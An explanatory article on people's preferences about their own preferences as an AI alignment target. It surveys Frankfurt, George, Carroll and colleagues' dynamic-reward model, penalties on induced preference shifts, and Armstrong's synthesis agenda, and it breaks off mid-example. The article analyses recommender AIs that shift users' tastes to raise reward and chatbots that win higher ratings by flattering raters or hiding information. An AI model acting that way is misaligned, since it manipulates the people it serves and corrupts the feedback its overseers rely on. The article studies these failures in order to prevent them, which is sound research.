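# People's preferences about how their own values change, as a target for AI alignment

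## What are preferences about one's own preferences?

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Philosophers and economists have analysed such preferences since at least the 1970s. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Meta-preferences matter to this field because an AI that learns someone's preferences can also change them. Several researchers propose that such an AI should also learn the person's meta-preferences and use them to decide which changes it may cause.

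Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant every evening what to watch. She is the assistant's *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts. Tonight she wants another episode of a dating show, but she would rather be someone who enjoys the long documentaries her sister keeps recommending. She would be glad if her sister's arguments or a gripping documentary changed her tastes. She would be furious to discover that the assistant had spent six months arranging her options to make dating shows bore her.

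We can ask three separate questions about her: what she wants, what she wants to want, and which ways of changing her she accepts. An assistant that has information only about what she wants will recommend dating shows for as long as she keeps watching them. If it also has information about what she wants to want, the six-month campaign starts to look like a favour to her, and only her views on acceptable ways to change her tastes rule it out.

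### Three definitions

The word "preference" has a broad meaning in this literature. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define it as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking something. Economists often use a narrower definition, in which choosing one option over another shows a preference for it. The broader definition includes habits and gut reactions but is somewhat vague. A preference about the world or one's own life, such as a taste for documentaries, is an *object-level preference*.

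*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) discusses recommender systems, the programs that pick the next video or product for a user. It classifies preferences by both whether a person likes something and whether they like having that preference.

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having that preference** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
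| **Dislikes having that preference** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't is a guilty pleasure. Someone who dislikes exercise, and dislikes that about themselves, has a guilty hatred. A volunteer who loves the work and is pleased to love it has a righteous pleasure, and a man who can't stand cruel jokes and is glad he can't has a righteous hatred. Viewing logs record whether people like a film but not how they feel about liking it, because the guilty viewer and the righteous one both watch to the end. Ashton and Franklin ask whether people who enjoy something guiltily go on to like different things from people who simply enjoy it, but leave the question open.

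The table does not account for time. A man can be embarrassed by his love of bad horror films and still want to keep it, so having a guilty pleasure does not imply wanting to lose it. Ashton and Franklin therefore distinguish the *conative preference*, a preference about what one's preferences will be in the future. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them more, to enjoy the many dishes that use them. A person can want that without feeling guilty about disliking mushrooms now. Ashton and Franklin also mention the psychologist Brian Little's example of an introverted professor who takes on extraversion to teach well. (Elsewhere, "conative" describes any mental state that aims to bring something about, and the earlier paper by Franklin and colleagues included wishes about future preferences under "meta-preference".) The distinction is useful because an AI can affect only what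 someone will prefer from now on. It can go wrong by causing a change the person did not want or by keeping them from losing a preference they hoped to lose.

A *preference-change preference* is a preference about the process by which one's preferences change. For example, someone may not care what their taste in music is now or what it will be in ten years, but still object to a streaming service instilling a taste in them on a record label's behalf. Ashton and Franklin contrast self-development, in which people change by seeking out knowledge or experience and mostly welcome the result, with manipulation, in which someone else deliberately changes them without permission. They do not require manipulation to be hidden, since a person can see how a trick works and still fall for it.

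Franklin and colleagues stretch the term further by counting published guidance on ethical persuasion as preference-change preferences. Their examples include the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposed right not to be manipulated, where manipulation means influence that fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. But Sunstein is proposing a general rule for how people may influence each other, and a particular person may want something else. A smoker might pay a hypnotist to get around the smoker's own reflective judgment. To learn this smoker's preference-change preferences, an assistant has to learn the smoker's view of hypnosis, even if it conflicts with Sunstein's rule.

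### Frankfurt's addicts and George's markets

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) asked what separates persons from other creatures. Animals also have desires, and some seem to deliberate, but he argued that only humans appear to have *second-order desires*, which are desires to have or not to have certain desires. One of his examples is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug, but he does not want to take it, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he can't. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that he wants the drug because he wants to want it.

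Frankfurt therefore picks out a stronger case, the *second-order volition*, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He thinks this is what makes someone a person, and he explains it with two people who have the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to prevail, but he always gives in to the craving. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same conflict but has no preference about which desire moves him to act. Freedom of the will, on this account, is being free to want what one wants to want. The unwilling addict lacks this freedom, even though in a literal sense he is doing something he wants to do when he takes the drug. Frankfurt adds a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would renew the craving if it faded. His will isn't free either,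 since the craving would move him to act whatever he thought of it, but he takes the drug freely because he wants to be moved by that craving.

Second-order volitions are not necessarily wise. Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form them capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake, and he grants that people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as much as about their first-order ones. This isn't a problem for his account, which uses second-order volitions to identify which side a person takes in a conflict among their own desires, since foolish people take sides too. It is more of a concern for anyone who wants an AI to act on these volitions.

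The economist David George applied the idea to markets. *Meta‐Preferences* (George, 1984) started from the strict economic definition, on which a person prefers one thing to another if they would choose it when offered both. *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences* (George, 1998) then used meta-preferences to address the puzzle of why people restrict their own choices, as a dieter does by keeping no biscuits in the house. Economists had modelled the dieter as two selves, with today's self restraining tomorrow's. George objected that if tomorrow's self would be perfectly rational in eating the biscuit, the model gives no reason to take today's side. Treating the dieter as one person with a view about their own appetites does give a reason, because removing the choice leaves them better off if it changes their preferences in a way they prefer.

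On this view, a change in someone's tastes can itself be a gain or a loss to them. In *Unpreferred Preferences*, George (2001) points out that people have no recognised property rights in their preferences. A firm whose advertising leaves customers with a craving they would rather not have therefore owes them nothing, much as a factory owes nothing for its smoke where nobody owns the air. He concludes that markets too often change people's preferences for the worse, and too seldom for the better, as judged by those people themselves. In *Preference Pollution*, George (2001) makes the case at book length using economists' own standard of efficiency, and discusses gambling, credit and entertainment. A recommender system trained to maximise engagement fits this pattern closely because, as Ashton and Franklin note, it has an incentive to change what its users like.

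### What "the smoker wants to quit" can mean

Frankfurt warned that "A wants to X" conveys very little by itself. It can be true of someone who feels nothing at the prospect of X, who believes they don't want X, or who would rather die than do it. "A wants to want to X" is no clearer. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a short talk about AI systems that learn people's values, Charlie Steiner lists three things that might be true of a smoker who wants to quit. They would take a pill that ended the habit. They have certain emotions and ways of talking, such as regret after a cigarette and plans to quit in January. Or, if they were training a superhuman AI, they would try to change its code so that it did not count smoking among their real preferences. Steiner says these "don't have a shared essence, but they have a shared pattern". He thinks of preferences in general as patterns in behaviour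 and thought that people use to predict and describe one another.

The choice of reading matters to a designer because each reading calls for a different measurement, and the measurements can disagree. Suppose a smoker talks about quitting every day but turns down the pill because he wants to quit by willpower. It would be more accurate to say that he wants to quit and has a preference-change preference that excludes pills than to conclude from the pill test that he has no wish to quit. A system that records only which offers he accepts, which is all the strict economic definition uses, cannot distinguish him from a contented smoker. What people say can also mislead, since some smokers say they mean to quit only to be polite.

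Editing the AI differs from the other cases because it need not change the smoker at all. A woman might intend to smoke until she dies and still not want a powerful AI to plan her future around a supply of cigarettes. She needs the AI to leave her habit alone and stop promoting smoking. The man who would take the pill needs someone to get it for him. An assistant that mixed them up would push a cure on her, or correct its records about him and offer no help. If Steiner is right, no further fact about what either of them "really" wants to want would settle which reading is correct, so the designer has to decide which signs count, and for what.

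### Meta-preferences as a target

That decision is part of choosing a *specification target*, which is whatever an AI is designed to learn and serve, as distinct from the evidence it learns from. A video service may record clicks because its target is to maximise them, or because they are evidence of what viewers would call time well spent. A viewer who becomes a compulsive clicker is a success under the first target, but under the second her clicks have merely become worse evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls approaches that align AI with human preferences "preferentist", and criticises them partly because preferences fail to capture much of what people mean by their values. Adding meta-preferences does not fully answer that criticism. A wish to be more generous is a preference about one's preferences, but it also relies on an idea of generosity that no ranking of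 options defines.

An alignment target could include meta-preferences as additional preferences to satisfy. A more ambitious plan uses them to decide which other preferences the AI should serve and which it may alter. This plan is more promising if meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, as Ashton and Franklin believe, though that is an empirical question. Franklin and colleagues also give an argument for the plan that does not depend on stability.

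Writers in many fields say that serving a person's interests means respecting their idealised preferences rather than their raw ones. These are typically the preferences the person would have after rational reflection, with full information, no pressure and enough time to think. Franklin and colleagues argue that idealising preferences doesn't make meta-preferences unnecessary, because the requirements for idealisation are themselves meta-preferences. Asking for calm reflection, for example, means preferring that calm preferences prevail over heated ones. Not everybody prefers that, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Franklin and colleagues also cite research suggesting that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones.

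Suppose a man proposes marriage in a rush of feeling. If he had spent a week listing pros and cons, he would have hesitated, but he would regard that hesitation as the less authentic response. Idealising his preferences through cool reflection would lead him to wait, while idealising them in the way he himself endorses would lead him to marry. His object-level preferences can't settle which procedure to use, because the procedures differ on which of those preferences to count. So what is in his best interests depends, at least in part, on which of his own states of mind he trusts.

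The argument is weakest when idealising a preference means only adding information. If a woman with a nut allergy orders a soup without knowing that it contains almonds, telling her serves a desire she already has, so we don't need a theory of which desires are best. The argument is much stronger for calm, consistency or length of reflection, because idealising in these ways does more than correct a factual mistake. But even if ranking preferences requires some standard, it doesn't follow that the standard must be the person's own. A designer who builds in cool reflection is relying on the designer's own preference about preferences. To conclude that the principal's meta-preferences are needed, one must also assume that people have authority over what counts as their own good. Ashton and Franklin rely on something like this assumption when they object that manipulation reduces autonomy. Philosophers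 who think that some things are good for people whatever they want will not accept it.

Even with that premise in place, a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held first-order one, as Franklin and colleagues say in a footnote. Teaching notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College ask students for a case in which someone would be more free acting on the desire they wish they lacked. A boy whose family has taught him to be ashamed of wanting to dance would be one such case. The woman with the dating shows is a milder one. She may love them a great deal, and her wish to prefer documentaries may be little more than a wish to please her sister. An assistant would need to know how strongly she holds each preference and how to trade one off against the other. Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, intends his procedure for synthesising a person's preferences into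 a single utility function to do this.

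## Why not simply serve what people want now, or what they will want later?

Armstrong's elaborate procedure is worth using only if simpler targets fail. An AI could instead serve what its principal wants now, or what they will want in the end, without asking how they feel about changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food, the assistant has to choose between her earlier and current preferences. The problem gets worse if its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, because the easiest way to satisfy her may be to soothe her worries about her health until she eats burgers without guilt. She would end up content with an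 outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

### A model in which the person can change

Engineers often describe an AI's decisions with a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the AI, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

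In the standard version, the reward function never changes. The *dynamic-reward model* (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues drops this assumption by adding a set of *cognitive states*, written θ, that the person can be in, each with its own reward function. Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step in which the AI takes action a in state s and the world ends up in state s′. The transition rule covers the person as well as the world, so the AI's action can change both. The reward function for any θ can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice's current reward function can score the burgers she will order next month.

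A cognitive state includes everything about a person that affects their scores, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. This is because Carroll and colleagues define someone's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would produce if applied to that person now, and existing techniques cannot cleanly separate a preference from hunger, a bias or a mistake. A change in θ may therefore mean only that someone has just eaten, or may even be noise in their answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that applications of alignment often rely on a single snapshot of people's preferences, and that showing whether and how preferences change requires data gathered over time. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend the model by tracking beliefs separately from preferences, so that correcting a false belief need not count as changing what someone wants.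 They also separate the AI's actions from the design of the interface, which is controlled by people rather than the AI.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best under every cognitive state the person could reach. If one policy is best under all of them, the AI can follow it, but otherwise someone has to decide which states' evaluations count. Treating the cognitive state, θ, as one more fact about the world and writing a single reward function that depends on it doesn't avoid this decision, because the designer still has to choose which preferences the function uses when the person's present and future selves disagree.

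### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's simplest ambiguous case, Bob is not a conspiracy theorist but could become one. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy content, which converts him or keeps him converted. If it does nothing instead, he is his original self at the next step. The scores are as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| **Original Bob** | +10 | −100 |
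| **Converted Bob** | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *real-time reward*, and argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement roughly follow it. Original Bob scores the first video −100, and converted Bob scores each later one 100. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and inaction 20. Over three, influence totals 100 and inaction 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90. The AI therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

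The claim that Bob's later delight outweighs his early disgust assumes that a point from converted Bob is worth the same as a point from original Bob, and nothing in the example supports that. If original Bob knew how the AI would use his scores, he could rate the first video at −1,000, and converting him would not produce a higher total until the horizon reached 13 steps. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep exaggerating indefinitely.

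Real-time reward can also favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it. In another of the paper's examples, someone starts in a state where she scores the AI's inaction 5 and its influence 0. Influence moves her to a state where she scores inaction 25 and influence 20. In both states, she would rather be left alone. Over two steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her once and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 25 = 25. The AI influences her only because she scores both actions higher afterwards.

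An obvious remedy, called *initial reward*, is to score every step by the preferences Bob had when the AI met him. This protects original Bob, who always values a video 110 less than inaction. But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first meets him. By his standards then, every video scores 100 and every pause scores −100, so the AI shows him conspiracy content at every step, even though he would return to his original self if it stopped for one step. If he returned by chance, the AI would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist over his objections. Holding a person to earlier preferences that they would otherwise have outgrown is called *lock-in*.

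*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related point that assistants that learn only from a user's history give no weight to the user's future selves. It suggests that the assistant update its picture of the user quickly. That would help someone who changes their mind independently of the assistant, but it does much less for Bob. As Carroll and colleagues point out, if developers ask a locked-in person again what he wants, he may ask for more of the same.

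### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, testing them on Bob and on Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he did become a poet, he would hate it. The table shows what each objective recommends for Derek and for a Bob who starts out unconverted, with a horizon of at least three steps.

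| Whose preferences count | Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Current | Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Current, one step at a time | Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Final | Final reward | Convert him | Push him until the last step |
| Natural | Natural shifts reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
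| Current, with only natural change allowed | Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Privileged | Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen Bob | Depends on the chosen Derek |
| Unanimous | ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

An AI that serves only someone's original preferences can still have reason to change them. A life of poetry is the best outcome by the standards of Derek's original ambition, so the AI pushes him into one and keeps encouraging him while he rates each step at −10. The AI aims only to give him what he originally wanted, but living that life makes him stop wanting it.

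**Current preferences.** An AI maximising real-time reward leaves Derek alone but converts Bob. *Myopic reward*, which counts only the next step, gives the AI no reason to convert Bob, though an already converted Bob still gets his videos. But some harmful influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and loses the user's trust later, so a myopic recommender serves it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this, but a longer horizon makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two reward functions, predictable transitions and a change that the AI cannot undo. In these cases, if the person's average score after the change can exceed the best average without it, an AI maximising real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

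**Final preferences.** *Final reward* scores the whole history by the preferences the person ends up with. The argument for it is that people often understand an experience better in hindsight. But it gives an AI even more reason to influence people than real-time reward does, because the person's original preferences don't count. Converting Bob scores higher than inaction even over a single step, since he rates his own conversion at 100 afterwards, while an unconverted Bob rates inaction at only 10. Carroll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, resembles final reward if each word of an answer counts as a step. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. Kanwal and Tran propose a condition called reflective endorsement, which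 requires that the person would approve of what happened, judging by their final preferences. Used alone, it has the same weakness, because a converted Bob would approve of his conversion. Kanwal and Tran intend it to work alongside other limits, including limits on manipulation.

**Natural preferences.** Two objectives compare the person with an *inaction baseline*, meaning how their preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. *Natural shifts reward* scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then. Derek would still dream of poetry if left alone, so the AI still pushes him into it. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI's initial plan is better for him. It shows him one more video, because he is still a conspiracy theorist at the first step, and then leaves him alone. But if the AI makes a new plan at every step, it shows him another video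 each time, and he remains a conspiracy theorist.

*Constrained real-time reward* is stricter and allows only policies under which the person develops exactly as they would have without the AI. That rules out all influence, including most of what people want from a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to help them change in ways they would not have managed alone.

**Privileged preferences.** A designer can also treat one set of preferences as authoritative, such as the person's idealised preferences. This works if the designer chooses the right set, but how to choose it was the original problem. Even a good choice may not prevent unwanted influence. For example, if a designer privileged Derek's ambition, the AI would turn him into a man who no longer had that ambition.

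**Unanimous preferences.** Carroll and colleagues' proposal, *ParetoUD*, allows influence only when every version of the person accepts it. A policy passes if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function. From the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that cannot be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. This generalises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which is whether the person judges the nudge beneficial both beforehand and afterwards.

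The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but all think staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. For Bob, the rule permits no videos. Original Bob vetoes them all because each loses him 110 points compared with inaction. Converted Bob gives inaction the lowest score he can, but he can't veto it, because the rule uses inaction as the baseline and doesn't require anyone to approve it. The same result is likely whenever a person's possible selves disagree sharply. Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real settings.

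Doing nothing seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energise her, or leave her as she is. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Under ParetoUD, the trainer leaves her on the couch. Under real-time reward, the trainer nudges her, but because the numbers are the same, the AI in Bob's story also turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

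Some people would say that Diana is entitled to her evening on the couch. Others would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but the numbers are identical in the two cases. No formula that uses only those numbers can produce different verdicts, and that includes each of these objectives if its setting is the same for both cases. A proper description would arguably include whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant in practice. Designers could at least try to elicit what each person thinks about being changed in this way. Diana may have hired the trainer to overrule her when she is tired, while Bob never asked anyone to overrule his opinion of conspiracy theories.

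### Trying not to change people at all

Other researchers have tried to stop AI systems from changing people, or at least from gaining by it. Everitt and colleagues proposed one such method in 2021. As Ashton and Franklin describe it, a recommender chooses content to suit the preferences the user would have had if they had never used the system, so it gains nothing by altering their actual preferences.

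Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a penalty instead. They compared each user with a user whose recommender picks items at random, and called the changes in the second user's preferences "natural preference shifts". Ideally they would have used someone who could survey all the available content and choose freely, but no data exist on such people. They then trained a recommender on three equally weighted scores for the items a user chose, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with the random recommender.

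In tests on simulated users, a recommender trained without the penalty scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, but −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. It had shifted users toward tastes that were easier to satisfy, and what they were watching had no value by their earlier standards. With the penalty, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, so engagement fell by about 30 percent, but users' preferences stayed much closer to what they would otherwise have been. The results were similar when the recommender trained on a model of users learned from past data. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they judged success by the same scores they had used in training. The experiment shows that the penalty keeps users near the chosen baseline, but it doesn't test whether the changes it prevents are harmful.

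In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the AI's incentive to change people's values without penalising change itself. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for it and deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. Someone's political beliefs are an example. The AI compares its options by calculating the reward each would get if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. A recommender deciding whether to show Bob conspiracy videos would rate them by the tastes he would have if he had never seen any, so it would get no extra reward for converting him.

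This doesn't guarantee that Bob stays unconverted. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may still change people systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else, so the method is safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings meet this condition, and argue that the simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' paper doesn't meet it either.

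Ashton and Franklin object that some users like the way a recommender changes them, and none of the three methods can distinguish these changes from unwelcome ones. Suppose six months of recommendations raise the enjoyment of documentaries from 3 out of 10 to 8 for the woman who watches dating shows but wishes she preferred documentaries. Over the same period, recommendations raise another viewer's enjoyment of conspiracy videos from 3 to 8. Without the recommendations, both ratings would have stayed at 3, so a penalty on distance from that baseline is the same for both changes. Ashton and Franklin conclude that the only way to distinguish them is to learn what the viewers think about having their tastes changed.

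This objection clearly holds against the penalty, and the 2022 paper already concedes that its method will punish some safe policies. How much that matters depends on the product. Never broadening anyone's tastes is a small flaw in a video service, but a maths tutor that must not make pupils more interested in maths is of little use. The objection is weaker against Farquhar and colleagues' method, which allows welcome changes and only stops the AI from pursuing them for its own gain. Learning people's meta-preferences would still require the causal work, because the system has to predict what change its recommendations will cause before it can ask the woman whether she would accept it.

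### What the rewards leave out

The dynamic-reward model has a similar gap, which Carroll and colleagues list among its limitations. Each reward function scores the state of the world, the AI's action and the next state of the world, but not the person's next cognitive state. Original Bob can therefore object to watching a conspiracy video, but he has no direct way to object to becoming a conspiracy theorist. His −100 might mean that he finds such videos tedious, or that he dreads what they would do to him. The AI could look for livelier videos if he is only bored, but those would be worse if he dreads being converted. If a video converts only half of its viewers and changes nothing else, Bob's reward function has to give the same score whether or not he is converted.

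In this model, a preference about influence can show up only indirectly, when influence is part of the policy that scores best. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions also evaluate the change from one reward function to another. For Bob, this would mean adding a term for the conversion itself. They think this might better capture personal autonomy and whether an influence is legitimate. It would still be unclear whether the term should reflect Bob's view before or after his conversion, since he may now be glad of a change that would have appalled him beforehand.

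## How would Stuart Armstrong's agenda build them into a utility function?

In June 2019, Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Research Agenda v0.9*, which describes how an AI could turn one person's preferences into a *utility function*, which gives every possible outcome a score. An outcome includes the person's state of mind and history as well as the state of the world, so Bob's function could reflect his view of his own conversion by giving a low score to any future in which he is a conspiracy theorist. The function uses the preferences he has at one chosen moment, so converting him later would not change the score.

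Armstrong calls the procedure *synthesis*. The AI finds many small preferences in a person's thinking and estimates how strong each one is. It extends them to situations the person has never considered and then adds them up. The person's meta-preferences raise or lower the strength of other preferences and can alter the procedure.

Armstrong writes of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one because he doesn't think people have a finished utility function for an AI to discover. When a commenter concluded that the AI would then have no "actual preferences" to check its answer against, Armstrong replied that this was one reason for his choice of word. He wants an adequate result, meaning one that respects most of what the person cares about and avoids disaster.

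### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an AI can't determine what someone wants from observing their behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including all of their biases and mistakes. The AI sees only the resulting behaviour and has to infer both from it.

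Suppose a man eats crisps every evening. He might like crisps and be good at getting what he likes, hate them and reliably pick whatever he hates most, or have no preferences and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour, so his behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Watching him for longer wouldn't help, because the result holds even if the AI knows what he would do in every situation. Whatever the AI does on his behalf, some reward function compatible with his behaviour would put its shortfall at half or more of the largest possible.

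When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that the rule fails here. One very simple theory is that the man gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever he in fact does, and always takes the largest immediate reward. Its program is barely longer than one that only describes his behaviour, while a realistic account of his tastes and biases needs a much longer one. Simplicity also can't distinguish the realistic account from one in which he wants the exact opposite and always acts against his own wishes. This part of their case is less rigorous, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

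Designers therefore have to add *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's wants or planning that no observation could establish. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree. In the agenda, Armstrong assumes that preferences are in people's mental models, where people label one situation as better than another. Two people who behave identically can have different mental models, so the proof no longer applies. But speech is also behaviour, so if the man says he loves crisps, the AI can't learn anything about his preferences from this unless its designers also assume something about when people say what they think.

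### Finding the small preferences

The basic unit of the procedure is the *partial preference*, a comparison inside a person's mental model that varies one thing and holds the rest fixed. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of someone deciding whether to invite a friend to a film. Their mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend, who is either there or not. Almost everything else in the universe could be different without affecting the comparison. Each partial preference also has a weight, based on how strongly the person holds it.

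Armstrong had trouble making this definition precise. According to *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, his original version compared two fixed values of a variable, so it couldn't express simple thoughts like "the more people smile, the better the world is". He later switched to a more general kind of ordering, which can express them but is further from how people picture their choices.

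The AI also has to work out what the parts of a mental model refer to, which philosophers call *symbol grounding*. Armstrong proposes testing each interpretation by its predictions. If a pattern of brain activity means "rabbit", it should tend to occur when a rabbit is nearby or when the person is about to mention one. If a pattern that supposedly means hunger never predicts eating, the interpretation is wrong. Some concepts, such as "natural" on a food label, are too loose to apply outside familiar settings. But people who call food natural usually have in mind that it is healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and an AI can apply those ideas more widely.

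A person thinks about very little at any given moment, so the AI needs a way to find out what they would think about everything else. Asking them questions can create preferences as well as reveal them, and a long enough conversation could create extreme ones. Armstrong therefore uses *one-step hypotheticals*, short imagined questions that reveal a preference without changing the person who answers. A question can start with an outlandish premise, such as your family being in space, but it can't include a long build-up that might sway the answer. He gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, because familiar concepts may not apply there. A full synthesis would need millions of answers, most of which the AI would have to predict.

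Short questions can also produce wrong answers when people mispredict their own preferences. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes someone who wants apples today and would want oranges tomorrow, but who wrongly expects to want apples again, and so answers incorrectly when asked today about tomorrow's fruit. The post treats this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time. In theory, assessing them at a single moment could be enough if the person has a meta-preference, such as wanting to follow their changing tastes, and the AI can predict the change.

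The AI also has to allow for mistaken beliefs. Suppose a man wants to date a particular woman because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. In Armstrong's plan, the AI records happiness and respect as his preferences, and steers him away from her if he is wrong about what dating her would bring. That is sensible if happiness and respect are all he wants from it. But if he also wants to be with her for its own sake, an AI that treats dating her only as a means to happiness removes one of his preferences while claiming to correct a factual mistake.

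### Extending the preferences and adding them up

Next, the AI groups similar partial preferences and extends them to cases the person has never considered. A fear of walking down one dark alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The extended preference applies to every possible world, but only to one aspect of it.

Armstrong wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to do this. Wei Dai, who has written about how an AI might learn to do philosophy, disagreed in a comment. He values the existence of good conscious experiences but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He argued that people handle such questions by philosophical reasoning and that an AI might need to learn to do the same. Armstrong agreed that machine learning was not up to the task yet, but said the problem was one of symbol grounding.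 Classifying it that way doesn't make it easier. Researchers can test an interpretation of "rabbit" by checking whether a rabbit is present, but nobody can check in the same way whether an unfamiliar machine is conscious.

Before the AI can add preferences together, it has to put them on a common scale. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that his current choice is to score the best possible outcome for each preference at 1 and the average outcome at 0. The AI then multiplies each scaled preference by its weight and adds the results. He says he found no scaling method with all the formal properties he wanted, but several that seem acceptable.

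The procedure also deals with contradictions by adding preferences up. Armstrong thinks people's preferences are rarely exact opposites, so the highest total usually comes from a compromise. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games. He treats *identity preferences*, which are about what sort of person one is, more cautiously. Wanting the economy to grow is a preference about the world, while wanting to believe only the truth is an identity preference. Armstrong thinks identity preferences are more fragile, so by default the AI combines them with a formula close to taking the minimum. If someone wants to be both honest and brave, making them extremely brave does little to compensate for making them a liar.

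### How meta-preferences change the weights

Meta-preferences mainly endorse or discount the preferences below them, which raises or lowers those preferences' weights. Suppose a woman could spend a free hour scrolling on her phone or reading. Her preference for scrolling has a weight of 6, and her preference for reading has a weight of 4. (These numbers are illustrative, since the agenda fixes no formula for this step.) She also wishes she cared less about scrolling. If that wish lowers scrolling's weight by 3, reading outweighs it by 4 to 3, and the AI helps her read. If the wish lowers it by only 1, scrolling still outweighs reading by 5 to 4.

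*Learning (meta-)preferences*, an earlier model, gave higher-order preferences precedence over all lower ones because it wasn't clear how to weigh them against each other. Under that rule, even her faintest wish to scroll less would override her desire to scroll. The agenda drops the rule, so in Armstrong's example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. The boy whose family taught him to be ashamed of wanting to dance could benefit from this change, but only if his love of dancing is stronger than his shame. The weights measure only how strongly he holds each preference, regardless of whether it came from him or his family.

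Armstrong worked through a longer example in *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019). A robot sorts red cubes (rubes) and blue eggs (bleggs) that arrive on a conveyor belt. Its preferences are strong but not entirely consistent.

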